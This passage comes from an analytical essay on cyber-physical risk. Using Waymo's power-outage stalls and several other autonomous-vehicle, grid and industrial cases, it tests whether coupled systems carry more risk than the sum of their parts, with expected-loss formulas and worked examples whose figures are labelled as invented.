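Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can also mark a region as having a power cut. Product director Chinmay Jain said at the city's hearing on 2 March 2026 that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out" when they meet a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In terms of the formula, Waymo now takes the high penalty for asking into account.

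This should prevent most of the queue, but it also removes the human check from many cars at once. If the software has a weakness at dark junctions, every car in the region will share it, and nobody will catch the errors. Waymo does not explain in its filing whether a car in a marked region would still send a help request when an officer is directing traffic.

Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking. It had at first withheld the number of stops as confidential, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, but later disclosed it voluntarily. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, exercises with local agencies, and public data on where and how long robotaxis stop. California's DMV announced it was working on rules to make remote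 staff responsive and accountable.

Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants regulators to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes both. Cummings's proposal would be expensive if it meant keeping 167 people ready for work that normally takes eight. Koopman's would let a company reduce the number of requests for help instead, but an earthquake could also cut the network connection that the cars use to send them.

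After a traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, a San Francisco supervisor sent Waymo a letter of inquiry, according to KQED. In November the DMV ordered the company off California's freeways after problems in construction zones, which were unrelated to power cuts (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The day after KTVU's report, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, a problem that the update telling cars about dark traffic lights does not address. Several robotaxis could not get through and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service again (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

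## When combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks

During the San Francisco power cut, the traffic lights, Waymo's remote assistance and its emergency hotline all failed on the same evening, and each failure would have been easier to deal with on its own. Similarly, Jacobs wrote in his 2018 thesis that when engineers combine cyber and physical systems, the risks are "even greater than the sum of both".

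### Jacobs's grounds

Jacobs starts with the harm that errors cause in each kind of system. In purely cyber systems, such as programs that search personal data for terrorists, errors can cost money, violate privacy and reduce public trust. In physical systems, such as bridges, railways and chemical plants, they can also injure people and damage the environment. Once software controls a physical process, its developers have to worry about injuries as well as money and reputation.

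Jacobs then adds two effects of the combination itself. The first is neglect. If software makes a bad decision, the blame could fall on its developer, the company that installed it or the operator, and if none of them feels responsible, all of them may be careless. The second is that false alarms, which are common in software, cost much more in the physical world. He cites a Ponemon Institute study in which companies spent an average of 21,000 hours a year on false security alerts, at a cost of about $1.3 million. That is about $62 an hour, roughly what an analyst's time might cost.

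He is more cautious in the chapter that contains the argument, writing only that the combined risk "seems" to exceed the sum of the separate risks. He does not measure this in that chapter or in the summary. The thesis includes a simulation, but it covers how classifiers trade false alarms against misses at the software level.

Jacobs's lists of harms cannot establish that the combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks, because they don't give amounts to compare. Everything on the cyber list is also on the physical list, so the combined system has the same five kinds of harm as the physical system alone. Jacobs also describes learning thermostats and robot vacuum cleaners, which are cyber-physical systems, and considers them fairly safe because their errors do little damage.

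In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems that act physically, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that the same perception model can be harmless by itself and hazardous once it is connected to actuators. This is correct, but it shows only that the software can do more damage once connected.

The point about neglect has less support. Lindhout and Reniers (2025) reviewed 190 sources in *Recent Cyber-Physical-System developments and their safety & security management risk factors* and listed accountability and liability among the concerns, partly because a growing number of parties have a stake in these systems. They did not measure whether this leads to accidents. In Tempe, one company developed the software, employed the operator and supervised both, so the neglect there did not require confusion between companies.

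The point about false alarms rests on the assumption that engineers would accept the same false-alarm rate in a machine as in an office program. Under Elkan's decision rule, they should raise the threshold when false alarms have worse consequences. This causes some additional misses, so the total risk may still rise, but by less than if the threshold had stayed the same.

### What "alone" means

To make the claim exact, one can define risk as expected loss, which is the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Write R for the expected loss of the coupled system, R_C for that of the cyber part alone and R_P for that of the physical part alone. The claim is then

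R > R_C + R_P

The left side is clear enough, but the right side depends on what each part does without the other. Suppose the driverless tram meets 100 obstacles a year. Its classifier misses 2% of them, and its brakes fail in 0.1% of the stops it attempts. Counting only collisions, the coupled system's expected loss is 100 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001), or 2.098 collisions a year. A human driver on the same line would miss 1% of the obstacles. (All these figures are invented.) The sum of the separate risks could then be any of the following:

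| Meaning of "alone" | Classifier | Tram | Sum | Coupled system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier disconnected, driver on board | 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 2.098 |
| Classifier disconnected, nobody on board | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2.098 |
| Each part fails while the other works perfectly | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.098 |

The tram is the same in all three rows, but the combined risk is almost twice the sum of the separate risks in the first, about a fiftieth of that sum in the second and just below it in the third.

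A transport company that wants to replace its drivers needs the first comparison. However, the excess there arises only because the classifier misses more obstacles than the driver does. If the classifier missed 0.5% of obstacles, the coupled system would have 0.6 collisions a year and the excess would disappear. The comparison in the last row better shows whether the parts make each other more dangerous.

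Jacobs does not say what controls the physical system when the software is absent. His purely cyber examples have no physical connection, which suggests one of the first two meanings. Under either meaning, the software's own physical risk is zero, so the claim depends entirely on what the software replaces.

### The limit on combined risk

Suppose now that an accident happens if at least one of the two parts fails, and that every accident does the same damage. Let A be the event that the software fails and B the event that the physical part fails. Then

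P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The sum P(A) + P(B) double-counts the cases in which both parts fail, so P(A or B) equals that sum minus P(A and B). Since P(A and B) cannot be negative, P(A or B) is never greater than P(A) + P(B), whether or not the failures are independent.

Engineers apply the same equation in fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures cause a whole system to fail. In *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) contrast these with attack trees, the equivalent for deliberate attacks. When an attacker has several routes, an attack tree uses the probability of the one most likely to succeed. For two routes to failure with a probability of 1% each, a fault tree gives 1.99% if the routes are independent and an attack tree gives 1%, both below the sum of 2%.

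When the combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks, coupling has made losses larger, made the parts fail more often, or created a hazard that neither part had.

For the losses, there is an exact formula. Write p_A and p_B for the probabilities of the two failures and p_AB for the probability that both happen. A failure of one part alone costs L_A or L_B, and a failure of both costs L_AB. The expected loss is

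R = (p_A − p_AB)L_A + (p_B − p_AB)L_B + p_AB L_AB

Subtracting the separate risks, p_A L_A and p_B L_B, leaves

excess = p_AB (L_AB − L_A − L_B)

provided that coupling changes neither failure probability and adds no hazard. A common cause, which makes the parts fail together more often, raises p_AB. This increases the combined risk only if a joint failure costs more than the two single failures together. If it costs less, the combined risk falls.

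In this example, each part fails with a probability of 1% and each failure costs 1, so the separate risks add up to 0.02. In the first column of results, the failures are independent, so p_AB is 0.0001. In the second, half of each part's failures coincide with a failure of the other, so p_AB is 0.005.

| Cost of failures in the coupled system | Independent failures | Half coincide |
|---|---:|---:|
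| 1 for one failure, 100 for both | 0.0298 | 0.51 |
| 1 for one failure, 2 for both | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 for one failure, 1 for both | 0.0199 | 0.015 |
| Nothing for one failure, 1 for both | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

If the joint loss is 100, the combined risk is about 1.5 times the sum of the separate risks when the failures are independent, and more than 25 times that sum when half of them coincide.

The last row describes two parts that back each other up. Here "alone" means that a part has to work without its backup, so its failure would cause a loss of 1. The combined risk is 1/200 of the sum of the separate risks if the failures are independent, but a quarter of the sum if half of them coincide. Jacobs's claim therefore does not hold as a general law, since the combined risk is below the sum in both columns.

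Chemical plants rely on such backups. For *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security*, Tantawy, Erradi and colleagues (2020) built a testbed with industrial controllers and a simulated reactor that can overheat. The industrial standard IEC 61511 requires the emergency shutdown to be independent of normal control, so the shutdown system has its own computer, sensors and valves. But a single control network connects both systems. If an intruder on that network disabled both, they would fail together despite their separate hardware. Tantawy and colleagues estimate that overheating could kill ten or more people, and they list no other independent layer of protection against it.

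### When coupling makes failures more likely

The formula for the excess assumes that each part fails as often in the coupled system as it does alone. Suppose instead that each of the two parts has a 1% probability of failure alone, and coupling raises one of these probabilities to 3%. If the failures are independent and every accident causes a loss of 1, the combined risk is 0.0397, almost twice the separate sum of 0.02.

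On the taxiway, the closed loop meant that one error could make others more likely, by moving the aircraft to a position where the network is wrong more often. In Tempe, the safety driver may have become less reliable, because people pay less attention to an automated system that seldom fails.

The effect can be much larger when many parts depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Each power station depends on one communication node for control, and that node depends on the station for electricity, so if either fails, the other fails too. A station or node also fails if it loses its connection to the main part of its own network.

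Suppose a few power stations fail. The communication nodes they supply lose power, which cuts other communication nodes off from the main part of the network. The stations that depend on those nodes then fail, more stations lose their connection to the grid, and the process continues until no further nodes fail.

In the final version of the paper, published in 2010, Buldyrev and colleagues derive the point at which both networks collapse. If the links are random and each node has k of them on average, at least a share of 2.4554/k of the nodes must survive the initial failure. A single random network needs only 1/k:

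| Average links per node | Initial failures that destroy a single network | Initial failures that destroy a coupled pair |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 75% | 39% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 1.8% |

A single network shrinks gradually as more nodes fail, but the coupled pair collapses abruptly. With four links per node, 31% of the nodes still work at the threshold, but almost none do just below it. The 2020 survey *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* attributes this vulnerability to failures that pass back and forth between the networks.

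In this model, the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses. Suppose half the nodes fail in one of the networks with four links per node. If the networks were separate, the damaged one would keep about 40% of its nodes working and the other would keep all of them, for a total loss of about 60% of one network. When the networks are coupled, both are lost entirely, which is more than three times as much.

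### When coupling prevents failures

The model includes the harms of coupling but none of its benefits. Grid operators install communication networks so they can see an overload and reduce it before more lines fail. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, added this function and often found that coupling reduced the risk of cascading failure.

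Researchers simulated the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. When a line fails, its current takes other routes and can overload a line hundreds of miles away. In the simulation, a control centre collects measurements every minute and calculates how to relieve the overloaded lines with the smallest cuts in supply and demand. It can measure and control only the nodes that have a working communication link.

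The researchers made 5% of the nodes fail at random and varied the share of grid nodes with a communication link. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and counted how often the grid could still meet at least half of the original demand. For comparison, they ran Buldyrev and colleagues' model on the same grid and checked whether more than half of the nodes stayed connected.

| Model | How failures pass between the networks | Effect of more coupling |
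|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev and colleagues' | Immediately, in both directions | Less robust |
| "Vulnerable" | Immediately, in both directions, but the control centre can relieve overloads | Less robust |
| "Intermediate" | A local power loss may disable a communication node, but the power node keeps running without remote control | More robust |
| "Ideal" | Communication nodes never fail | More robust |

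The result therefore depends mainly on what happens to a power station when it loses its communication link. Coupling is harmful if the station shuts down but helps if it continues under local control, even though power cuts can still disable some communication nodes. Korkali and colleagues consider the "vulnerable" version unrealistic, because operators design grids to keep such failures from spreading and almost always give communication nodes batteries.

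The two groups also interpret the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 differently. Buldyrev and colleagues present it as a cascade in which failed power stations shut down communication nodes, which in turn shut down more stations. According to Korkali and colleagues, communication failures hindered repairs and so prolonged the blackout rather than spreading it to more places. Both accounts imply that coupling increased the loss.

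The fragility of coupled networks also depends on how their nodes are paired. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, networks with a few highly connected hubs are especially fragile when coupled, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. Korkali and colleagues, however, found such networks to be the most robust. They made the communication network by copying the grid and changing 10% of its links, so most hubs depended on other hubs.

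Some coupling may also be better than none or a great deal. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) studies networks modelled on connected power grids, which can take over load from each other. The chance that a cascade disables more than half of one network fell by 70% as the researchers raised the level of interconnection from 0.0005 to 0.075. Above that level, the chance rose again, partly because more cascades arrived from the other network. Korkali and colleagues found no such optimum, but they studied a grid and its control network, which do different jobs and cannot share load.

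All of these results come from models, because researchers can't repeatedly black out a country as an experiment. Korkali and colleagues acknowledge that real grids will behave differently from their simulations. Still, their results show that a coupled system can be safer than its physical part alone, which is the opposite of what Jacobs claimed.

### When safety and security conflict

Coupling also means that measures against accidents and measures against attacks affect the same machine. Kolb and colleagues distinguish four relationships between them. A safety measure may depend on a security measure, as when a braking computer is safe only if nobody can alter its program. The measures may reinforce each other, since a detector that compares sensor readings with the physics of a process can reveal both tampering and a stuck valve. They may also conflict or be independent.

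The standard example of a conflict is a door. A locked door can trap people in a fire, and an unlocked one lets burglars walk in. Suppose, with invented figures, that a locked door has an expected loss of 1 a year from fire and none from burglary, while an unlocked door has none from fire and 0.5 from burglary. A fire-safety expert would leave the door unlocked, a security expert would lock it, and each would calculate a risk of zero. But the building has only one door, so its total risk is at least 0.5.

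More generally, no setting can reduce the fire risk or the burglary risk below its own minimum. The total risk is therefore at least the sum of the two minima, and it is higher whenever no single setting achieves both. In that case, separate teams that each assume the best setting for their own risk will underestimate the combined risk, even if each team's calculation is correct.

A lock that opens when the fire alarm sounds helps people escape a fire, but an intruder can also set off the alarm to release the lock, as Kolb and colleagues mention. Neither an ordinary lock nor an ordinary fire alarm has this weakness, so the hazard comes from connecting them.

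*Safety Graph* (2026) describes the same pattern in industrial plants, where the prescribed response to a physical fault can give an attacker a new way in. For the Tennessee Eastman chemical process, separate analyses of attacks and faults found no path to a certain critical failure, but a combined analysis found one. The researchers then checked each step of the path on a test bench. This is good evidence that coupling between attacks and faults can create new hazards, but it does not show how much those hazards add to the expected loss, because the path may still be extremely unlikely.

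Some conflicts appear only after something has gone wrong. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) gives the example of a Facebook outage in which a security measure stopped engineers from logging in remotely to repair the fault, so they had to go to the equipment in person. The security measure and remote repair each made sense for the problem they addressed.

Engineers have few tools for measuring such effects. Kolb and colleagues compared 14 methods for analysing safety and security together and found that none introduced a new way to model or measure the interaction, which they call "still ill-understood". Most of the methods combine existing fault trees and attack trees, so analysts have to know about an interaction before they can include it.

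Even cyber risk alone is hard to estimate. A good assessment method should produce estimates close to the true risk and give the same result when other experts repeat the assessment. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Cyber-Physical Systems* (AlHarmali, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 methods published between 2014 and 2023 and found their effectiveness limited. If an estimate of R_C could be wrong by a factor of ten, comparing R with R_C + R_P will rarely show whether the combined risk exceeds the sum.

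### The cases compared

The following table applies these distinctions to the cases from the earlier sections. The water plant and the power grid come from the section on attack detectors. The fourth column shows how coupling could have raised the risk above the sum of the separate risks.

| Case | Error | What turned it into harm | Possible source of excess | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
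| Aircraft on a taxiway | Wrong heading or position, including false alarms and misses | No actual harm; in the model, one wrong turn leads to others | More failures, because errors take the aircraft to unfamiliar positions | Rejecting doubtful images |
| Needless emergency braking | Type I | A vehicle following too closely | Larger losses, because the alarm operates the brakes | Taking the traffic behind into account |
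| Uber in Tempe | Type II, with a type III element in the path prediction | Erased positions, suppressed braking and an inattentive operator | More failures, because automation reduces attention; a large joint loss | Keeping the positions, or leaving Volvo's brakes on |
| Cruise in San Francisco | Wrong side of impact | The car pulled over with the pedestrian underneath | A new hazard, created by the fallback | Staying put while the impact location was uncertain |
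| Water plant | Type II | No actual harm; in tests, the controller acts on false readings | A new hazard, because intruders can reach the process through the network | For the tank, a cumulative test with a low threshold |
| Power grid | Possible type III, in the cost formula | No actual harm; the costs exist only in a calculation | None shown | Dividing by the number of samples |
| Waymo in the power cut | Abstention, with a type III error in the request rule | Hundreds of cars needed help at once | A large joint loss from a common cause | A request rule that allows for the queue, or an earlier suspension |

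An entry in the fourth column does not prove that the total risk exceeded the sum. The Tempe crash shows that the software and the operator could fail together. To show an excess over ordinary driving, one would need to compare the expected harm per mile for Uber's test cars with that for comparable cars with ordinary drivers, and a single death is not enough data for that comparison.

The earlier robotaxi example shows the effect of a joint failure most clearly. With 20 people on duty for a fleet of 1,000 cars, 900 cars stood still. If every request had been answered immediately, about 167 would have stood still. The other 733 were waiting only because other cars needed help at the same time.

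Batteries for traffic lights, a measure outside the software, could have reduced this loss. In 2017, Korkali and colleagues recommended them for important roads as a cheap way to make road traffic less dependent on the power supply. In San Francisco, the robotaxis would have made many fewer requests while the batteries kept the lights working.

In the Cruise crash, as with the fire alarm that releases a lock, a response intended to reduce one danger created another, although nobody attacked the car. Neither a classifier without a car nor a stopped car with no driver or software could have dragged anyone. But a human driver could also have pulled over without realising that someone was underneath, so the hazard is new only compared with a car that nobody is driving.

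Emergency braking is the only case with real crash data on both the harm that coupling prevents and the harm it may add. In the example based on Cicchino's figures, the system reduced crashes from 200 to 170. Software that is not connected to brakes causes no crashes, so the separate risks add up to 200 and the combined risk is 15% lower. This counts every crash equally, and the comparison could change if the crashes in which the car was hit from behind were much more severe than the ones the system prevented.
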